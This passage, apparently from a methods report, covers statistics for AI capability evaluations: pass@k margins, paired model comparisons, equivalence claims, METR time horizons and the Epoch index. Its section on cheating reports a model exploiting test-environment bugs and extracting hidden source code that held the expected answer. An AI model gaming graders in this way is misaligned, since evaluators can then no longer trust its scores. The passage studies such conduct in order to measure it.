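The same approach works for pass@k. In this example, pass@5 is 43 per cent, with a population standard error of 5.9 points calculated from the spread of the per-item estimates.

The fixed-test formula can understate uncertainty on a short test. Model B from the earlier example gets a standard error of zero because it had no mixed results on any item. Milletarì and Kundu warn that ten failures in ten tries do not establish a success rate of zero. The population formula treats the items as a random sample, but experts nearly always pick dangerous-capability items deliberately, and it is hard to say what larger population those items represent. Still, no real attacker will attempt the test items, so a claim about what a model could help someone do should carry the population formula's wider margin.

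NIST also recommends a richer method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each AI model. It can give narrower margins for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two sets of public reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about formal logic, the models averaged about 83 per cent. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. A reader could roughly separate these two kinds of variation for a single model from its histogram. To fit the full method to several models at once, the reader would need to know which counts belong to the same item.

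### Items that come in groups

The population formula treats 60 items as 60 separate draws. Testers often write items in families, such as five variants of one task, and a model that solves one variant will probably solve the rest. In the extreme case, the 60 items are twelve families of five and the model does equally well on every item in a family, so the test gives only twelve independent results. The standard error is then 11.6 points instead of 5.2, and the histogram would not show the difference.

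*HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2025), describes a framework that groups items into subdomains and subdomains into domains. It assumes that the success rates of related groups come from a common distribution. The estimate for a group with few results can then draw partly on results from related groups, which statisticians call partial pooling.

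In the simplest HiBayES example, an outsider needs only four numbers: the question count and the number of correct answers in each of two domains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions once each, with estimated success rates of 47 and 84 per cent. HiBayES estimates overall performance at about 65 per cent, halfway between the two rates, whereas pooling all the questions gives 78 per cent because there were more reasoning questions. Without the domain totals, a reader couldn't tell which method had produced a headline figure.

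Luettgau and colleagues observe that ordinary standard errors are much narrower than their own intervals. In this example, the difference seems to be because they compare a single standard error with a 95 per cent interval. Their interval for coding is 44 to 49 per cent, and an ordinary 95 per cent interval is 44 to 50. Partial pooling should make more difference with small groups, and they recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

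Domain totals are no longer enough once a model tries each item repeatedly. Luettgau and colleagues ran several models about ten times on each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of general-purpose AI agents. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time, much like model B. A single success rate for a whole group of tasks cannot describe this pattern, so they gave each task its own rate in their statistical model. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that this fitted the data better than a single rate per group.

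For a private test, the tester should publish one histogram for each group of related items, labeled with a neutral code instead of the topic. If the groups are so small that their results would give clues to the content, the tester can instead release only a standard error that accounts for the grouping. Part of the GAIA analysis would be impossible with either release, because it estimates a separate effect for each task and so must track each task across AI models.

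### Which items, which run, and how many more attempts

The histogram doesn't show which items the model solved. In the 60-item example, the ten items it solved every time might be routine background steps or the most hazardous ones on the test. If the tester later finds that one item had a faulty grading rule, outsiders cannot remove that item and recalculate, because they don't know which count to change.

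The histogram also omits the score of the best full run. Suppose model A took its ten-item test ten times and solved each item once. The histogram is the same whether all ten successes came in one run, for a best score of ten, or one came in each run, for a best score of one. One perfect run and nine blank ones would be extremely unlikely if the attempts were independent, but could happen if only one version of the prompt worked, which a tester would want to know. Anyone who follows the advice to report the maximum as well as the mean has to publish the maximum separately.

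The most serious gap for judging misuse is how often a model would succeed if given more than n attempts. Testers make ten attempts because each one costs money, but a determined attacker may make thousands. An item with no successes in ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent bound. Singh and Singh prove that even a perfectly known histogram, from an unlimited number of items, generally does not determine pass@k for any k above n. For example, a model with a success rate of one in a thousand on an item and a model with a rate of one in a million would both probably fail all ten attempts, but in ten thousand attempts the first would almost certainly succeed at least once and the second would have only about a 1 per cent chance of doing so.

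The success counts also limit what the failure rate could be after more attempts. If R is the chance that all n attempts at a randomly chosen item fail, the chance that all of a larger number k fail lies between R^(k/n) and R. In the 60-item example R is about one half, so the failure rate after a hundred attempts could be anywhere from 0.1 to 50 per cent, and pass@100 anywhere from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Pass@100 would be 50 per cent if the unsolved items are impossible for the model, and 99.9 per cent if all the items have the same modest success rate. The rest of the histogram rules out the second case here, since the model solved ten items every time, but it may still leave a wide range.

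The range of failure rates consistent with a histogram can be narrow or extremely wide. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to work out how well 16 attempts per problem could have determined the failure rate after 1,000. Across four sets of mathematics and programming results, the highest failure rate consistent with the histogram was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the histogram for one set of school mathematics problems left almost no uncertainty about the failure rate after 1,000.

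Many forecasts estimate pass@k at large k by fitting a curve to its values at small k and extending it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why the most common curve, a straight line on logarithmic scales, predicts poorly. The points on the line come from the same attempts, so their errors are not independent, and the straight-line pattern typically holds only at large k, where there is no data. In one of Singh and Singh's comparisons, a forecast from another standard family of curves understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85. A tester who publishes such a forecast should name the curve and release the histogram with it, so that readers can see how much of the forecast comes from the data and how much from the choice of curve.

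She can also make good use of a limited budget by giving more attempts to the items the model has not yet solved. The number of attempts then differs from item to item and depends on earlier results, so a single histogram of successes no longer summarises the data. She would instead need to publish a two-way table of how many items had each combination of attempts and successes, along with her rule for when to stop.

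## Two models compared on the same private items

Many decisions depend more on how a model compares with its predecessor than on its own score. Suppose a tester gives two models one attempt at each of 100 private items, and the older model gets 60 right and the newer one 70. If she publishes both percentages with 95 per cent confidence intervals, the intervals will be 50 to 70 for the older model and 61 to 79 for the newer. Because these intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that the test found no real difference.

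That conclusion may be wrong. Each error bar allows for the luck of which items ended up on the test, but both models answered the same items, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. The more the models tend to succeed on the same items, the more of this luck cancels out when we subtract one score from the other.

### The number of items both models solved

Readers need only one more figure, the number of items that both models got right. Together with the two totals and the size of the test, it determines the full 2×2 table of right and wrong answers. If both models solved the same 52 items, the older model alone solved 8, the newer alone solved 18 and neither solved the other 22.

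Let b be the number of items that only the older model solved, c the number that only the newer solved, and n the number of items on the test. The gain is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)² ] / n )

The same totals of 60 and 70 are compatible with very different results:

| Both right | Only older right | Only newer right | Neither right | Standard error of the gain | 95% interval for the gain |
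|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 points | 4.1 to 15.9 |
| 52 | 8 | 18 | 22 | 5.0 points | 0.2 to 19.8 |
| 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 | 6.7 points | −3.1 to 23.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 8.3 points | −6.3 to 26.3 |

In the top row, the newer model solves every item the older one did and ten more, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck. When both models solve the same 42 items, their successes are unrelated and the interval for the gain includes zero.

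If the items are independent draws from a large pool, the four counts are a sufficient statistic for the chances of the four outcomes, and therefore for the gain. The intervals describe performance on that pool, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. The counts contain no question text and don't show which items fall in which cell. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) already prints all four counts for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

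### Miller's advice

Quinn McNemar published a significance test based on b and c in 1947. The standard reference for applying this kind of paired analysis to language models is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, encourages authors of technical reports to give the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation r between their item scores. If SE_A and SE_B are the models' separate standard errors, then

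SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r )

For right-or-wrong items, r contains the same information as the number of items both models solved. In the example, r is 0.80 when the models have 60 solved items in common and zero when they have 42. On a 100-item test, r to two decimal places is enough to recover the exact count, so a tester who publishes r has in effect published the 2×2 table.

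Publishing overlapping figures also lets readers catch mistakes. In one of Miller's invented examples, the separate standard errors and the correlation imply a paired standard error of about 2.6 points. He prints 2.1, although his conclusion is the same either way.

When only the two accuracies are public, evaluators usually fall back on an unpaired test, as in the software package *evalci* (2026). This test treats the models' successes as unrelated, which usually makes it too conservative. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the limits that two accuracies place on the correlation between the models' successes. Here the limits are −0.53 and 0.80, which correspond to the bottom and top rows of the table, so the accuracies alone don't determine whether the gain is significant.

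In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model alone. This rule of thumb suggests a paired standard error of just under 5 points in our example, which would put the lower end of the interval barely above zero. Wang suspects the pattern arises because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. The rule may be less reliable on dangerous-capability tests, where one model may refuse a whole group of items that another answers.

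Repeated attempts let paired comparisons detect much smaller differences. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. A 2×2 table cannot summarise results from repeated attempts. If the tester has already published each model's histogram of success counts, she needs to add only one number for readers to calculate the paired standard error. She gets it by multiplying the two models' success counts on each item and summing the products over all items.

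### Small tests and related items

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95 per cent intervals for a single model contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. Paired intervals also contained the true value less often than they should on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals instead.

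Another correction is the exact version of McNemar's test, which *evalci* uses when the models disagree on fewer than 25 items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement. The choice can matter in a close case. With totals of 60 and 70, the ordinary interval excludes zero if the models solved at least 52 of the same items. The Bonett–Price interval excludes zero if they share at least 53, and the exact test gives a significant result if they share at least 55. All these methods, including the Bayesian one, use only the 2×2 table, so readers can choose their own method if the tester publishes the counts.

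No method can extract much from a very short subtest. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 test items per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of them, a strict test needs a gap of about 34 points to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language. A virology subtest with 26 questions would have the same limitation.

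Miller also gives a standard error formula for items that come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error of a model's score was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he did not. The paired version of his formula adds up the newer model's net gain within each group. Suppose our 100 items are 20 families of five, and the newer model solves everything the older did plus ten more. The standard error of the gain is 6.7 points if those ten items make up two complete families, and 2.2 if they come from ten different families. The 2×2 table is the same in both cases, so the tester should also publish how many families had each net gain.

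Even this correction fails when there are few families. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, built mathematics tests of 100 problems by filling in templates with different details. Scores varied between tests with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem had its own template, and 9.2 points when there were ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, the intervals Qiu calculated by resampling whole templates contained the true value only 85 per cent of the time, because ten are too few to show how much templates differ.

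Qiu's remedy is to estimate from earlier results how strongly scores on related items correlate, and widen the ordinary interval accordingly. If each family has V items with correlation ρ, the interval grows by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). This brought coverage back to between 93 and 98 per cent on the mathematics tests. The owner of a private test often has results from earlier models, and could use them to estimate ρ and publish it without the items. But Qiu studied scores of single models. To compare two models, the owner would need the correlation of the differences between their scores on related items.

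### A table for many models

For twelve models, the tester can publish twelve totals and, for each of the 66 pairs, the number of items both models got right. These 78 numbers are enough to compare any two of the models, however many items the test has. An error bar for each model cannot replace them, because the uncertainty in a gap depends on which two models are compared. In Wang's example, two models behave almost identically and a third is very different, so the gap between the first two is much less uncertain than the gap between either and the third.

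Many ranking methods also need only pairwise counts. Hariri and colleagues list several voting rules and the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins over others. A win here is an item that one model solves and the other does not.

With 66 comparisons, about three would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if all twelve models were equally good, so readers need a stricter standard. They should also expect many close pairs to remain undecided. Kotawala examined the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a public test with 12,032 questions. Four gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably, and that number rose to six after allowing for questions grouped by subject.

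The pairwise table does not show patterns across three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C are tested on four items. In one case, all three solve the first item, and each solves a different one of the other three. In another, A and B solve the first item, A and C the second, B and C the third, and no model solves the fourth. In both cases, each model solves two items and each pair of models has one solved item in common. But someone with access to all three models could solve all four items in the first case and only three in the second.

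With three models, eight counts, one for each combination of successes and failures, would distinguish these cases. With twelve models there are 4,096 combinations. Most are empty on a typical private test, and publishing the counts for the rest amounts to publishing the response matrix with its columns shuffled. The pairwise table also omits how many items exactly one model solved, exactly two solved, and so on, which outsiders need to refit the Rasch model.

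### Claims that a new model is "no more capable"

A developer can't conclude that a new model is no more capable than its predecessor just because a test found no significant difference. With a small enough test, a developer could almost always report that result. Suppose both models score 60 out of 100, and each answers ten items correctly that the other gets wrong. The estimated gain is zero, but the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is 7.4 points. If the models' successes were unrelated, the limit would be 11.4 points. Neither result rules out a gain that might matter.

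To show that two models are equivalent, the developer must choose a margin, the largest difference it will treat as unimportant. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gain larger than the margin and the other to rule out a loss larger than the margin. To show only that a model is "no more capable" than another, the developer needs just the first test. If two equally capable models disagree on 20 per cent of items, that test needs about 495 items to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 5-point gain. The developer must also run both models in the same way, because a changed answer format can hide a gain.

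Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, which takes less memory to run, was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance or item-level results for the tasks behind the claim. Singh calculates that ruling out differences above 2 points takes 1,855 items when the two models disagree on 12 per cent of items, the typical rate. That many items gives Singh's stated 80 per cent chance of success for a one-sided claim, such as that the compressed model is no more than 2 points worse. For equivalence in both directions, the chance falls to about 60 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent would take about 2,570 items.

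The developer should choose the equivalence margin before seeing the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from its data, so it doesn't declare equivalence and says only that it has excluded effects of at least that size. A margin can also be too wide. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages for four models, but called performance in the two languages "practically equivalent" because its margin was 10 points. A margin that wide may be reasonable for puzzles, but on a test of weapons skills a 5-point gain could include the one step that attackers had been unable to complete.

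A newer model can solve items that the older one failed even when their totals are identical. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, and in 128 of them the models solved different items. In our example with 60 right answers each, the newer model solved ten items that the older one failed. Some of these may be luck, which repeated attempts would help to show. The newer model also failed ten items that the older one solved, but these failures don't offset the gains if the older model is still available, because an attacker can use whichever model works. Together the two models solve 70 items rather than 60. A developer who claims that a newer model is "no more capable" should therefore publish the number of newly solved items as well as the upper limit on the average gain.

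## Time horizons and capability indices computed from summaries

Governments and developers want to know where a long series of model releases is heading, as well as whether one release improved on another. This requires a scale that can measure both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2026. A single test rarely provides one, because the early models fail every item and the later ones solve nearly all of them. Two published measures address this problem. The time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines average scores from dozens of tests. Anyone can extrapolate the trend in either measure without seeing a test item.

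### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, tests how well AI agents carry out long pieces of work on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people, not how long the model runs. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing financial trades thirty times faster.

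Kwa and colleagues assume that a model's chance of success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of the task length t increases:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and β is the steepness of the curve. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by exp(β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at about 0.6, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. The formula has the same shape as the Rasch model, with log length in place of difficulty, but METR takes the difficulties from human timings and fits a separate slope for each AI model.

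### Two sums

Let x_j be the log length of task j, and let y_j be 1 if the model completes it and 0 if not. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate results, as for the Rasch model, gives

p(y | h, β) = exp(β·S·log h − β·L) / Π_j (1 + exp(β(log h − x_j)))

S is the number of successes, Σ_j y_j, and L is the sum of the log lengths of the tasks the model completed, Σ_j x_j y_j. The denominator depends on the task lengths but not on the results, so S and L are sufficient for h and β given the list of lengths. A tester who runs 228 tasks once each can replace the 228 results with these two numbers.

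Suppose six tasks take people 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, so that their log lengths run from 0 to 5. Three models attempt each task once:

| | Tasks completed (minutes) | S | L | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 2, 16 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 | 5.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Model B | 1, 4, 8 | 3 | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 5.7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Model C | 2, 4, 8 | 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 5.7 minutes | 24 seconds |

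Six tasks are far too few for a reliable curve, but they show how the sums determine the curve. Models A and B completed different tasks and get the same curve. Model C failed the easiest task, which makes its curve flatter. Its 50% horizon is the same as theirs, but the longest task it can complete 80% of the time is shorter, at 24 seconds.

On the best-fitting curve, the expected values of S and L equal the observed ones. A reader who knows the six lengths can put them into model A's curve and recover S = 3 and L = 5. Since the 50% and 80% horizons determine the curve, a tester who publishes both at full precision has in effect published the two sums. If the lengths are public, L can show which tasks a weak model completed, just as a weighted score can, so the tester should round the horizons. Two significant figures are enough because the margin of error is often a factor of two.

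Many testers publish only S, as a percentage, and one number can't determine both the horizon and β. For other people's benchmarks, METR fixed β at 0.6 and found the horizon at which the expected average score matched the published one. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut came within a factor of two of the full method and usually within 25 per cent. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a much steeper curve, where it gave horizons that were much too long for high scores. The shortcut would suit a private test, because it needs only human times and one percentage. METR would like human timings for several more benchmarks, including the dangerous-capability tests CVE-Bench and ProtocolQA.

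### Weights, penalties and resampling

METR's own calculation has more parts. The current suite, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. METR divides the weight of each task by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. Each model also attempts a task several times, typically eight. The two sums become

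S = Σ_j w_j s_j and L = Σ_j w_j x_j s_j

where w_j is the weight of the task and s_j is the share of attempts that succeeded. Outsiders now need each task's weight as well as its length, but still only two sums per model. Strictly speaking, these are no longer sufficient statistics, because the weighted formula is not the probability of the data. They do determine METR's curve.

Until March 2026, METR's program also included a regularisation term, a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. METR called this a mistake, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The penalty depends on β but not on the results, so it doesn't change which sums are needed. An outsider who had the sums, lengths and weights could have removed it without METR's help.

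METR also tried fitting one common slope to all the AI models, which predicted results on unseen task families better than any of the alternatives. This version needs even less data, only S for each model and a single L summed over all models.

Reproducing the margin of error requires much more data. METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. An outsider would need every task's family, length, number of attempts and number of successes to do the same. If the tester resampled only whole families, two sums per family and the lengths of the tasks in each would be enough. That would be about 160 numbers for each model on METR's suite, although the sums for a family with only one task reveal that task's result.

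A trend needs its own margin of error because all the models attempt the same tasks, so part of the error cancels, as it does in a paired comparison of two models. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. An outsider who has only the published horizons and their intervals cannot work out how much of the error cancels. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to predict when agents could do a week's or a year's work. It resamples the AI models instead of the tasks, and acknowledges that the resulting bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

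### What METR releases

METR keeps most of its tasks private. It has published the prompts and solutions for 34 of the 228, about 15 per cent, with a request not to train on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and the raw data, and plots each model's success rate on every task, including the private ones, against the task's length. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses these lengths to estimate how much working time people spend on tasks above a given length.

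Outsiders can test the curve with the detailed results, but not with the two sums alone. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted more flexible curves to METR's data on 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons in this range, Nguyen and Fithian's estimate falls outside METR's 95 per cent interval.

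They also found that repeated attempts add less information than METR's formula assumes. In 83 per cent of cases, one model's attempts at one task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if the chance of success depended only on task length. For example, METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for a model.

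As a check, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon with every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done so well on five research-engineering tasks. Contamination could explain those results, but Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

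A tester who won't release results task by task can still make some of these checks possible. Separate sums for the public and private tasks would add only two numbers per model. A table of attempts and successes by task length would let readers fit other curves. Nine rows, each covering a fourfold range of lengths, would span METR's suite, which runs from one second to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used bands of this width to show where METR's curve misses the data. METR estimates that only 80 per cent of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of the true length, but readers could not use these figures to correct wrong lengths, because the effect on L of changing one task's length depends on how often the model completed that task.

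### When the model cheats

The tester has to decide what counts as a success before adding up successes. Some of METR's tasks produce a continuous score, which METR converts to a pass or fail by comparing it with human performance. Cheating makes the decision much harder. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

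METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Effect on the sums | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | Add nothing to S or L | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | Add nothing, and the attempts no longer count as attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Add to both S and L | Over 270 hours | None given |

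A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" could not work out the other two figures, because that number already reflects METR's decisions about which attempts were cheating and how to treat them. The three figures differ so much partly because the suite has few long tasks to constrain the curve. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

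The standard rule of scoring a stolen answer as a failure seems fair, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have completed the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut, in which case the rule underestimates its ability. Leaving these attempts out avoids assuming either that the model could do the task or that it couldn't, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. A reader worried about cyberattacks may think that breaking into the grading system is evidence of a dangerous skill, though not the one the task was meant to test.

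The best solution is to publish the result under each rule for counting cheating attempts, as METR did. A tester who publishes sums can do this by also publishing the amounts that the cheating attempts would add to S and L if they counted as successes. To leave the attempts out, readers would also need to know how many there were on each task, since removing them changes the task's success rate. None of these figures would reveal how the model cheated, a detail that could expose part of an item in a private test.

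### An index built from averages

The time horizon requires human timings, which are expensive and don't exist for most tests. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a method that needs only each model's average score on each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

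score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

This is the two-parameter logistic curve applied to whole benchmarks instead of items. C_m is the model's capability, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, so a model should score 50 per cent when C_m equals D_b. Ho and colleagues estimated all these parameters together from 1,324 average scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme parameter values. Shifting or stretching the whole scale would fit equally well, so they fixed it by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

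Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to link them. A private test could be added to the index in the same way if its owner published one percentage per model and tested enough models that also have public scores on other benchmarks. The index's 38 benchmarks already include Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

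The weakness of using averages is that the result depends on how testers divide up their questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although no answer has changed. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on one benchmark and 40 per cent on another, and both have the same known difficulty and slope. Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting capability predicts 50 per cent on each. If the owner of the second benchmark splits it and reports 40 per cent on both halves, that prediction falls to about 47 per cent. A method that used every question would give the same estimate before and after the split.

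This distortion affects any tester who publishes subtotals by subject, though subtotals otherwise make a mixed test more informative. The tester can avoid it by also publishing the overall average and naming that as the figure for the index. Alternatively, whoever computes the index can give each of the two subtotals half the usual weight. The standard fit also gives an average over the roughly 16,000 questions in the general-knowledge test MMLU the same weight as an average over a few dozen questions, even though luck affects the second far more.

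### Forecasts

Readers can forecast time horizons from METR's published figures with simple arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings longer. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 197 days since 2019, which would put a one-month horizon in early 2028. The rate since 2023, 131 days, gives mid-2027, and the rate since 2024, 89 days, gives early 2027. The choice of starting year moves the date by more than a year, and readers can choose their own because METR publishes the horizon of each model.

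The Epoch index has no natural unit. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on the original scale, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and GPT-5 scored 2.65 against 1.60 for GPT-4. To make these numbers easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's horizons and found a close relationship (R² of 0.85):

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · C_m − 4.58)

By this formula, a gain of 0.55 points a year doubles the horizon about every four months. Ho and colleagues forecast a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and convert it to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But their formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Neither matches 17 weeks, so the trend in the index is safer to rely on than its conversion into weeks.

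Both measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues date the change in the index to April of that year, after which the index rose almost twice as fast. Kwa and colleagues also noted that the horizon may have been growing faster since 2024. This agreement is only moderately reassuring because the two series include many of the same AI models. In simulated data with no acceleration, the index method falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

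The time horizon describes something concrete, but it becomes unreliable once the tasks are too easy for the models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The time unit may also mean less than it seems to. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability without converting it into time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's horizons. Evaluators can keep extending the index by adding harder benchmarks, but no one can tell from a forecast of "4.4" what a model will be able to do.

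The index allows a more specific forecast for a private dangerous-capability test. The owner can estimate the test's difficulty and slope from the models she has already run and publish those two numbers. On a hypothetical test with difficulty 3.0 and slope 2, for example, a model with GPT-5's capability should score about 33 per cent. If the best models keep gaining 0.55 points a year, one should reach 50 per cent about eight months after GPT-5. The forecast works poorly when nearly every model has failed the test, because it is hard to estimate difficulty from low scores alone. It also assumes that the dangerous skill rises with general capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and a model could exceed its predicted score on a weapons test in the same way.

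## An open archive of item-level data and the faults that totals hide

If an answer key is wrong, or if models can guess an answer from how the options are worded, the error affects every total, histogram and forecast computed from the scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that readers can't find such faults from totals. It calls for anyone who publishes a benchmark result to also publish the text of each item, the conditions of the run, and every model's responses and scores.

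When newer models score higher on a benchmark than older ones did, they may be more capable, the items may have become too easy to tell good models apart, or the items may have leaked into the training data. The average could be the same in all three cases, so a reader needs the results on individual items to know which explanation is right. Every run produces these results, but most testers discard them once they have the average.

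To show that open release is practical, Jiang and colleagues built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. Each dataset has responses from between 11 and 252 models. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of 22,235 models, but its item-level file is optional.

The owner of a private test could not currently contribute to OpenEval, because its format requires the text of each item. She could still release the response matrix, which contains all the scores without the text. Researchers who study human tests already reuse these matrices in bulk. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) analysed 504 of them from a shared archive, the Item Response Warehouse, to measure how often people's abilities depart from a bell curve. How useful this middle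 option would be for AI tests depends on how many of the known faults can be detected from scores alone.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Jiang and colleagues begin with two statistics that psychometricians compute for every item. Item difficulty is the average score on the item across all models, so a high value means an easy item. Item discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on the item and their totals on the rest of the test. It serves the same purpose as the slope in the two-parameter model but doesn't require fitting a curve.

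Take six models, numbered from weakest to strongest, whose totals on the rest of a test are evenly spaced:

| Item | Solved by models | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| B | 1, 4 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| C | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.5 | −0.88 |

Strong models do better than weak ones on item A, about the same on item B, and worse on item C. A wrong answer key could produce the pattern in C, because models that gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

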